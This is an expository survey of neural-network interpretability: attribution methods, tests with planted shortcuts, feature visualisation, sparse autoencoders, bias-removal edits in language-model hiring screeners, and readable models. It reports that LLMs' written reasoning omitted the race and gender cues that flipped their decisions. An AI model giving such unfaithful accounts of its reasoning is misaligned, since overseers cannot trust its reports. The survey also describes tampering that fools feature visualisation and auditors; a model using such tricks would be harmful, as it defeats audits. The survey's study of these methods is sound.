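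Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to find circuits in neural networks. Deciding whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its answer on one input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to agree with the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ2p-complete. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if one allows a circuit that is somewhat too large or a method that sometimes fails. Finding the smallest group of units whose removal changes the answer is similarly hard. The proofs concern plain layered networks, but transformers contain such networks, so the results also bear on attempts to find circuits of individual units in language models.

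A circuit can match the network on all of a few thousand test examples and still differ from it on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains the "interpretability illusions" that other researchers have reported, in which a simplified account of a network fits the test data but fails elsewhere.

Adolfi and colleagues also describe an easier target, a circuit that gives the right answer on one input and contains at least one unit known to be essential. One way to find such a circuit is to turn units off one after another until the answer changes. The units that were on just before the change form the circuit, and the last unit turned off is essential to it. This needs at most one run per unit, but the circuit may include any number of units that contribute nothing. If the first unit turned off is essential, the circuit is the entire network. They argue that a well-known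 automated method, which removes components one at a time if the effect is small, succeeds mainly at this easier task.

Newer methods also avoid the exact search. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose running time grows only with about the square of the number of places it covers in the network. The method infers the connections between these places from an estimate, so its speed doesn't conflict with the hardness results.

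A computer can also quickly find every unit that responds strongly to all the inputs in one set and to none in another. An engineer could use this to look for a unit that detects hyphenated surnames. She would have to supply the two lists of names herself, so the search only works for a concept she has already thought of.

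## Explanations of single decisions, tested on classifiers with known faults

Engineers usually explain a network's decisions one at a time, with fast approximate methods. Researchers test these methods by building a fault into a classifier and checking whether the explanations reveal it.

### Gradient maps and LIME

An attribution is a number given to each input feature for its share in one decision. The simplest attribution is the gradient of the score with respect to the inputs, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes. Here the inputs vary and the weights stay fixed, the reverse of training. For an image, engineers colour each pixel by the size of its gradient to make a heat map.

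In a ReLU network, the gradient is the list of weights in the linear region that contains the example. When both partners have signed, the score of the XOR network is 1.5 − x1 − x2, so each signature has a gradient of −1. This is correct because withdrawing either signature would raise the score. But the region may end very close to the example, and the weights change beyond its edge. SmoothGrad reduces the dependence on one region by averaging the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the input. Another variant, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the ReLUs.

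LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's weights. It makes altered copies of the example, runs the classifier on each, and fits a weighted sum to the scores. The weights of that sum are the explanation, and they depend on how far the copies are from the original. For the XOR network at (1, 1), copies with tiny changes give each signature a weight of about −1, like the gradient. If the copies are the four possible files in equal numbers, the best-fitting weighted sum gives both signatures a weight of zero.

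### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to a classifier, one compares the example with a baseline, such as an average applicant or a black image. Let v(S) be the score when the features in the set S have the example's values and all others have the baseline's. With d features, the Shapley value of feature j is the sum, over all sets S that leave out j, of

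|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

This amounts to switching the features from the baseline's values to the example's one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in score when feature j switches. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, averages the score over many values of the other features instead of using a single baseline.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list the four axioms that Shapley values satisfy. The values add up to the difference between the example's score and the baseline's (efficiency). Features that always contribute equally get equal values (symmetry), and a feature that never changes the score gets zero (dummy). A feature's value for the sum of two models is the sum of its values for each model (additivity).

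This works well with a weighted sum. The lender's function was 2 × income − 3 × missed payments − 4, with income in tens of thousands. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments scores −2, while a baseline of 50,000 and one missed payment scores 3. Income accounts for −2 of the −5 difference and missed payments for −3, whichever is switched first.

In the XOR network, the order matters. Take the example (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0):

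| Order of switching | Change from x1 | Change from x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | +1 | −1 |
| x2 first | −1 | +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0 |

Both values are zero, although flipping either input flips the decision. The axioms require this because the example and the baseline both score −0.5, so the two values must add up to zero, and by symmetry they must be equal. The converse of the dummy axiom is therefore false, because a feature with a value of zero may still decide the case. Integrated Gradients, a related method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the example, also gives zero for both inputs, since the gradient is +1 on the first half of the line and −1 on the second.

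### An impossibility theorem for attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem extends to every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the example's score and the average score of the baseline. It is linear if, when the decision function is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

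Suppose two lenders score applicants only on income. Lender A adds 1 point for every 10,000. Lender B adds 2 points for every 10,000 up to 40,000, then subtracts 1 point for every further 10,000. An applicant earns 50,000, and the baseline is an income of 20,000. Both lenders score her 3 points above the baseline, so a complete and linear method must attribute 3 points to her income in both cases. But a pay rise would raise her score with lender A and lower it with lender B.

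The proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the example and any attribution, some function has both, because one can bend the function between the example and the baseline until it produces that attribution. If someone uses attributions to judge whether a score rises or falls with income, then in the worst case their rates of correct answers for rising and for falling functions add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem requires a kind of classifier flexible enough to bend in this way, such as ReLU networks, and a baseline that includes inputs some distance from the example.

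The theorem can't show whether trained networks bend this way, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The image test was harsh because it treated every pixel as a separate feature, while people who read heat maps look at whole regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related failure for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead.

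A more direct method is to change the feature and run the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether ten given pixels, such as those under a watermark, affect the output. Provided that the output can't change too abruptly, the test gives no false alarms, and if a 5% change in the pixels has an effect of more than 1%, the test detects it at least 90% of the time. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so someone has to choose a small set of pixels to test.

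A dishonest lender can also exploit explanations. LIME and SHAP run the classifier on artificial inputs, and a classifier that recognises these inputs could treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. Popoola and Sheppard cite demonstrations that both methods can hide discrimination, and conclude that no explanation made after training can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Such explanations may still help find faults, which is easier than certifying a classifier.

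### TCAV and influence ranking

Heat maps show where in an image the score is sensitive, but the viewer has to work out what that region means. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures sensitivity to a concept the user chooses, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The user runs the network on images with and without the tag, records the internal features in one layer, and fits a weighted sum of those features that separates the two sets. The weights form a direction in the space of internal features, pointing from "no tag" towards "tag". The sensitivity of a class to the tag is the sum of each weight times the gradient of the class's score with respect to the same feature. A positive result means that a small step in the tag's direction raises the score.

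Influence ranking explains a decision by the training examples behind it. It estimates how the loss on one test example would change if a given training example counted slightly more and the network were trained again. The estimate is

−(gradient of the test loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training example's loss)

where H is the table of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how it curves as the weights change. For a weighted sum with logistic loss, each gradient is (p − y) · x. A training example therefore tends to have a large influence if the classifier makes a large error on it and it shares features with the test example. The estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks.

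### Faults planted in X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three kinds of explanation on networks with a known shortcut. The networks sorted X-rays of hands into five age groups, graded arthritis in X-rays of knees, or identified ten breeds of dog. The team created the shortcut by adding a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of only one class.

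To check that a network relied on the signal, they took images that lacked it and that the network had put in other classes, added the signal, and measured the share that switched to the linked class. They called a network "spurious" if this share was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This gave them known faulty and known sound networks for the same task.

They compared heat maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and more than 0.75 high. They measured three things:

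- **Signal known:** on images with the signal, how closely does the faulty network's map match a map that marks only the signal?
- **Signal unknown:** on ordinary images, how similar are the maps of the faulty and the sound network? If they look alike, a user who has only ordinary images gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** on images with the signal, does the map of a sound network mark the signal too?

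The results for the hand X-rays were as follows:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag unknown | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm for the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur known | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The heat maps of faulty networks marked the tag fairly well, but the maps of sound networks also marked it moderately, although those networks did not use it. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in sound networks (0.76) than in faulty ones (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. The team knew exactly where the blur was, and none of the four methods reliably marked it.

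The figures for an unknown tag are harder to interpret. Three of the four are low, so the maps of faulty and sound networks did differ on ordinary images. But a hospital that has bought one classifier has no sound version to compare it with, and an odd-looking map of an untagged hand gives staff no reason to suspect a tag.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but it missed the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the team tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV's scores did not differ significantly between faulty and sound networks. The team also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so that nobody has to name them. The cutting step isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

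Influence ranking brought up tagged training images when the test image had a tag, so the user again had to know what kind of image to choose. A common check on such rankings measures what share of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. This check could mislead, because the share rose in the faulty networks.

### Two hundred people judge the classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told some participants about possible false signals and left the others blind. The median ratings were:

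| Explanation shown | Sound, blind | Faulty, blind | Sound, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No blind group conclusively rejected the faulty networks. Among the participants who knew what to look for, only those with TCAV did. In the blind groups, each kind of explanation lowered the median rating for faulty networks from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change, but with influence ranking, sound networks also got a 3. SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated sound networks a point higher than faulty ones, though a neutral 3 is unlikely to stop a hospital from using a faulty classifier.

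The experiments covered only image networks and a few explanation methods, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to other kinds of data. All the signals were artificial, and each belonged to a single class. Real shortcuts may be easier to notice if they look odd to an expert, or harder if the network uses them only some of the time.

### A trained classifier that reads the heat maps

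Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, whose full title says that some explanations "may be effective". They first criticised the similarity measure. In an artificial test with simple drawn shapes, a perfect heat map scored 1.000 for a known signal and pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found that unrelated images score close to zero, so the scale seems to depend heavily on the images or on how it is calculated.

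Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a second classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. They trained the second classifier to tell faulty networks from sound ones using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

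Accuracy with Integrated Gradients heat maps was 0.72 to 0.83 on one set of shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on another. Accuracy with rankings of influential training examples was 0.68 to 0.89 across the two sets. On the second set, the heat maps revealed the fault even for images that had no signal and belonged to unaffected classes, although such maps contain no obvious clue that a person could use.

This is good evidence that heat maps contain more information about faults than people can see. It doesn't show that anyone can use them to find an unknown fault, because the second classifier learned from 70 networks that had exactly the fault in question and were labelled as faulty. An engineer who can build such a collection already knows the fault. The result leaves open whether a classifier trained on many kinds of fault would recognise a new one.

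### Confirming a suspected fault and discovering an unsuspected one

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest if one separates testing for a suspected fault from finding an unknown one. An engineer who suspects that a network uses hospital tags can pick images with tags, choose the class that the tags might indicate, and look at the heat map or run TCAV. She can also erase the tags and see whether the network's predictions change, which avoids the false alarms. An engineer without a suspicion doesn't know which images, class or concept to choose.

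Newer tests with planted signals mostly apply to an engineer who already suspects a particular fault. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to some of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and computed maps that show which parts of training images influence a decision. When more training pictures contained the patch, more of the most important pixels fell inside it. But the researchers had also added the patch to the test pictures, which were of ships. *Hide and Seek* (2026) similarly varies the share of a class's training images that contain a planted block of colour, from none to all, to test whether attributions to real concepts shrink as a network relies more on the block.

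People also do better when an explanation shows the fault directly. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared charts of biased models with and without explicit numbers for the direction and size of each feature's effect. The numbers improved understanding by 0.68 standard deviations, but made viewers perceive bias only slightly more (0.22) and trust the model slightly less (0.26). *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) went further by showing participants, who made parole decisions, how the system's ethnic bias compared with an outside standard. This method requires someone to choose and measure the bias first, and the study had only 48 participants, none of them experts.

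*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people tried to predict a classifier's decisions, including one with 242 participants and a network deliberately biased in telling huskies from wolves. Participants who saw uninformative explanations predicted less accurately than those who saw none. Heat maps may add little for experts. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a network's prediction, and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The gain from the map was not statistically significant. That study didn't test whether the surgeons could spot a faulty network.

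Explanations have also exposed faults that nobody had suspected. In the best-known case, researchers found that an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes heat maps for many images and groups similar maps into clusters. A person then looks at each cluster instead of at single images, and can easily notice a cluster of horse pictures whose maps all highlight the same corner, even if they weren't looking for tags.

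Several recent methods build on this idea. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticizes the common practice of checking heat maps image by image, without statistical tests. It divides images into blocks and tests whether the blocks' importance ranking differs between models over a whole dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups heat maps to find unknown shortcuts that vary from image to image. For sound recordings, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) extracts the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, then uses language models to describe them and list recurring concepts. A person then judges which concepts are shortcuts.

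SpRAy did less well in an independent test. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, applied it to networks trained on little data, with a shortcut so strong that almost no training images contradicted it. Correction methods based on explanations generally worked better than the alternatives. But most of the correction methods tested require information about which images contain the shortcut, and SpRAy identified these images poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. The only broadly suitable alternative Delzer and Bender knew of was labelling the images by hand, which requires a person who already knows what to label.

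## Reading the features inside a trained network

The last layer of a neural network computes a weighted sum, as the lender's simplest classifier did, but its inputs are internal features instead of incomes and missed payments. Anyone who could name those features could read the sum. Suppose a network's score for "ship" turned out to be

2 × (hull) + 1.5 × (open water) − 1 × (wings)

With a readable list of the network's features, a reader would see that it partly relies on the water, even if she had never suspected it. This would be an advance over explanations of single decisions, which mostly help people who already know what to look for, but it is difficult to find names for the features.

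### Images made to excite a unit

Researchers use feature visualisation to try to identify what a unit detects, by producing an image that gives the unit a very high value. A computer starts with random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's value with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the value, and repeats. If the resulting image is full of feathers, the researcher concludes that the unit detects feathers.

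Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether that conclusion is safe. They began by building networks that defeat the method. Let F be the value of a unit that responds to feathers and D the value of one that responds to donuts. Let E be the output of a small added classifier that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With f replacing negative totals with zero, and k a very large number, the new unit is

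A = f(D − kE) + f(F − k(1 − E))

A unit can be altered so that it responds only to feathers in photographs but to donuts in synthetic images. Feature visualisation uses a synthetic image, so it shows a donut. When researchers altered the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an older ImageNet network, in this way, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use this method to mislead an auditor.

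Few engineers would deliberately tamper with their own network, so the team also examined an ordinary one. They generated an image for each class and compared the internal features it produced with those produced by real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the features of an image made for "cat" were about as different from those of real cats as the features of a photograph of something else. They became more similar only in the last third. The check covered one network and only the units of its last layer. A synthetic cat could reasonably differ from a real one in fine texture, but the mismatch extended to middle layers, where units supposedly respond to parts such as paws.

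A more basic problem is that knowing a function's maximum reveals little about its other values. Take two units that compute 0.9x1 + 0.1x2 and 0.1x1 + 0.9x2 from two pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Both units peak at 1 when both pixels are white and bottom out at 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. If only x1 is white, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem applies to neural networks in general. Without further knowledge of a unit, the images that activate it most and least aren't enough to guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image will score closer to the maximum or the minimum. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network and other evidence to confirm what one finds.

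### Why one unit has several meanings

Single units may also be the wrong parts of a network to name. In *Glyph*, a study of medical data, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write that each number in the internal summaries they examined typically mixes unrelated clinical findings. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has units, which causes little interference if those features rarely occur together.

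Suppose a layer of the lender's network has only two units to record three rare facts about applicants. The network can give each fact its own direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart (these units have no ReLU, so their values can be negative):

| Fact | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcy | 1 | 0 |
| Fraud conviction | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recent move abroad | −0.5 | −0.87 |

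To check for fraud, the next layer multiplies the two values by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the products. The total is about 1 for an applicant with a fraud conviction and −0.5 for one with either of the other facts, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. The next layer can recover all three facts this way, as long as each applicant has at most one. But unit 1 responds to all three, so no single label fits it. Storing three facts in two values also causes interference when an applicant has more than one. If she has all three, the values cancel, and the layer can't distinguish her from someone with a clean record.

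Larger layers have room for many more directions. In a layer of 2,048 units, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02, on a scale where identical directions overlap by 1. Thousands of directions can therefore share the layer with little interference. Nothing in the training loss rewards a network for giving each unit one meaning, so many researchers look for meaningful directions instead of units.

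### Linear probes

Like TCAV, a linear probe finds a direction for a chosen concept by fitting a weighted sum of one layer's features to examples labelled for that concept. If the probe does well on new examples, the layer contains information about the concept.

A network may ignore information that a probe can read from its features. Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, where b is 1 for applicants with a hyphenated surname and 0 for everyone else, and the score is 3a − 2. A probe can detect hyphenated surnames perfectly from b, but changing b never affects the score. To learn whether the network uses a direction in feature space, one has to change the features along that direction and see whether the decisions change.

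### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made such changes in language models that screen job applicants. They varied the race and gender that an application suggested and asked the models whether to offer an interview. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the team added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. For Mistral Small, the gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 points to 11.

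Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in the model's written reasoning for any of them.

Their remedy works on each layer separately:

1. Average the internal features over texts about each of two groups, such as men and women. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
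2. Find how far each group's average lies along u, and let b be the midpoint.
3. Replace every list of internal features v with v − (v·u − b)u.

With u = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 2, the list v = (5, 1) has a component of 3.8 along u. The edit subtracts 1.8 times u and gives (3.92, −0.44), which has a component of 2 along u. Applying the edit to every text gives them all the same value along u and leaves their components at right angles to u unchanged.

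The edit requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on four open models. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to below 1. The edit worked on real résumés even though they had computed the directions from short artificial texts. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models' scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

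This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the directions changed the decisions. It doesn't prove that all information about race is gone, since the edit removes only one direction per attribute in each layer and a model may encode the attribute in other ways. The method also needs two groups of texts to average, so someone has to name the attribute first. Karvonen and Marks think models very probably have many other biases that have received less scrutiny.

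### Where shortcuts sit

Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, so they didn't need to know where a model represents race. Someone who reads the features of only one layer has to choose which layer to read, and the right choice depends on the shortcut.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers each. They used three shortcuts: a handwritten digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, the landscape behind a bird, and a person's gender as a clue to hair colour. For each, they prepared clean training images, in which the shortcut was useless, and skewed ones, in which it nearly always predicted the label. They trained some blocks of a network on clean images and the rest on skewed ones, then counted errors on clean test images. With the digit shortcut, training all the blocks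 of one network on skewed images raised its error rate from 7% to 52%.

No single block accounted for the whole effect. With the most strongly skewed images, a last layer trained on clean images removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors, even though all the earlier blocks were trained on skewed images. So the earlier blocks still contained most of the legitimate information, and an ordinary last layer made too little use of it. When only the last layer was trained on skewed images, the digits and landscapes caused almost no extra errors. The last layer apparently relies on these shortcuts only if earlier blocks have built features for them.

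The blocks that build those features vary. For the digits in one transformer, the second and third blocks contributed about 80% of the effect that Tsoy and Konstantinov call "encoding". For gender, the fifth block contributed about 60% in all four networks. Someone who inspects an early layer could therefore miss a cue that the network builds later, and they can't know which layer to inspect for a shortcut they haven't yet discovered.

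### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for directions without labels or a chosen concept. They rely on the assumption behind superposition, that a layer uses many directions but each example involves only a few of them. The version in *Glyph* takes a list of internal features x and works as follows:

1. Multiply x by a table of weights and add offsets, which gives a score for each of 8,192 directions.
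2. Keep the 40 highest scores and set the rest to zero.
3. Add up the 40 corresponding directions, each multiplied by its score, plus a constant, to rebuild x as closely as possible.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version. In the lender example, an autoencoder that may use only one direction at a time can rebuild x for every applicant who has just one of the three facts, provided its directions are the three rows of the table. If its directions were the two units, it would fail for applicants with a fraud conviction or a move abroad, because each of those facts involves both units. The limit on active directions therefore favours directions that match the three facts.

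The directions a sparse autoencoder finds in a given layer also depend on the autoencoder's design. Standard designs tend to split broad concepts into narrow ones. Holland and colleagues required the first 128 directions to rebuild x on their own, then the first 512, and so on, so that broad concepts would come first.

### A comparison with plain probes

A good list of concepts should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines from a language model's internal features. For each task, they fitted a weighted sum of the autoencoder directions that differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding this autoencoder probe to several standard kinds would improve test results for an engineer who always picks the probe that does best on validation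 data.

With plenty of balanced data, she would choose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average result would be slightly worse. The autoencoder also gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. When the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, it often did worse than a plain probe.

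Labels for the directions were somewhat useful. In a task about whether a text contains the phrase "living room", one of the eight selected directions seemed to respond to living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. A language model ranked the eight by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top direction slightly improved results on the altered texts, increasing by 0.024 the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

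One reply is that these tasks favour probes because they come with labels. When nobody knows which concept to look for, there is nothing to train a probe on. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders might be useful elsewhere, and cite earlier work in which they helped to find and remove bias in a classifier. They also tried autoencoders on the more open-ended job of finding misleading correlations and other faults in datasets. The results looked promising, but simple methods without an autoencoder did about as well. The lack of labels is therefore a good reason to use autoencoders for discovery, but we still need evidence that they find things that simpler methods miss.

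### Concepts found in medical scans

*Glyph* is a large attempt at this kind of discovery. Holland and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results from 14,652 patients. For the scans, they used Merlin, an existing network that summarises each scan in 2,048 numbers, and found 343 features in these summaries. They then tried to interpret the features associated with at least one disease diagnosed one to four years later.

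To label an image feature, the researchers gave a language model the reports of 20 patients in whom the feature was strongly active and 20 in whom it was inactive, and asked what characterised the active group. They then tested the label on 40 other patients, half with the feature active, in random order. The model had to sort these patients into the two groups using only the label and their reports. The researchers called a feature interpretable if the model sorted at least 75% of the patients correctly. Of the image features they tested, 52.5% were interpretable, compared with 88.6% of the features from the reports.

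A label would rarely pass by luck. If the language model picked 20 of the 40 patients at random, it would reach 75% about once in 500 tries. But the criterion is lenient, since a label can still pass if the model puts 10 of the 40 patients in the wrong group.

A feature that fails can still be meaningful. When radiologists looked at the scans directly, they could identify a meaning for many of the image features that had failed, though Holland and colleagues don't say how many. One was active in patients whose bowels were severely distended and full of fluid. The reports didn't consistently mention this condition, although the feature was associated with later sepsis.

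The autoencoders also isolated tubes, drains and traces of surgery, which no one had specified in advance. A classifier could easily use these as shortcuts, as happened with surgical ink in skin cancer, and people look inside networks hoping to find such shortcuts. However, the features come from general summaries of patient data, not from the score of a particular classifier. A classifier built on those summaries could use them, but one would still have to test whether it does.

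### Missing and mistaken labels

The image feature with the most disease associations in *Glyph* has no satisfactory name. It was linked to 96 of the 141 diseases studied, and 52 of those links remained after adjustment for age, smoking and other measured factors. It often occurs in patients without a gallbladder, but that doesn't explain its associations. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be a previously unrecognised sign of disease. If a hospital built a risk score on these features, this one could have a large weight even though nobody can identify what it represents.

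The score may also use information that none of the listed features capture. An autoencoder rebuilds its input only approximately, and when Holland and colleagues replaced the original summaries with the sparse features, they kept most, but not all, of the ability to predict disease.

Even a label that passes its test remains a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. Some features in *Glyph* needed a label that combined several distinct findings. The network may have mixed them, the autoencoder may have failed to separate them, or they may occur together in patients. In the last case, a wrong label can do as well on the test as the right one. If nearly all patients with drains are severely ill, the label "severe illness" will pass even if the feature responds only to the drains. Telling the two labels apart requires scans of severely ill patients without drains, or of healthier patients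 with them, and a researcher will only look for those scans if she already suspects that the feature responds to drains.

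## Classifiers built to be readable

An engineer can restrict training to functions whose parts already have names, instead of training a network and then trying to name its features. The lender's score, based on incomes and missed payments, was such a function. Many engineers assume that this restriction makes a classifier less accurate.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the assumption a myth. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

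1. Explanations of an opaque model can be wrong about what the model computes.
2. If the input features are meaningful and well prepared, a readable model is usually about as accurate as an opaque one.
3. People should therefore use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment.

Rudin states the first premise more strongly, writing that explanations "must be wrong" because a perfect copy of a model would make the original unnecessary. This is true only if the explanation is a simpler model that imitates the original. A statement such as "the missed payment alone guarantees this refusal" can be exactly right without replacing the model. But the argument depends only on the weaker premise, which the experiments with planted faults support.

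A model fitted to imitate a classifier can also mislead people about how the classifier works, even when the two give the same answers. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica reporters fitted a weighted sum to its scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the weighted sum could use race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. Her objection concerns how COMPAS works and doesn't rule out racial bias, since a score that uses only age and criminal history can still be biased through them.

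She considers a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are. She admits that readable models take more expertise and computation, and that companies may earn less from them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and partly supports her point about computation, since methods that explicitly keep models small took significantly longer to train.

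Readable models have practical benefits too. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it. It also needs more than 130 answers about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

### Rule lists, point scores and curves

Rudin's main example of a readable model is a rule list for predicting arrest within two years:

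- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. A program called CORELS found it by minimising

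(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in general, but CORELS can discard most candidate lists without trying them, and it solved this case in under a minute. A small decision tree is similar, but it can apply further tests after either a yes or a no.

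A point score is a weighted sum with small whole-number weights. Rudin reproduces one that uses five items to predict arrest within three years of release. Four items are worth one point each and one is worth −1. A person released at 22 with two earlier arrests gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and the total of 2 corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. Someone released at 45 with no earlier arrests scores −1, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%. These percentages come from subtracting 1 from the score and applying the logistic function.

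A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so the score can rise over part of a feature's range and fall over the rest:

g(x) = b + c1(x1) + c2(x2) + … + cd(xd)

Each c is a function of a single feature, so a person can plot it and read off the feature's contribution at any value. The plot would distinguish the two lenders whose income rules SHAP could not tell apart. But no sum of one-feature curves computes XOR, because a curve can do no more than a weight when its input is always 0 or 1. Adding a term that depends on both features solves this, and engineers can draw that term as a heat map. Terms for three or more features are much harder to draw.

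### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate rule-learning system produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

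The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that followed the prediction and sent them home would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low. The test set could not reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients in it had received the same care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of the project, remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question this rule.

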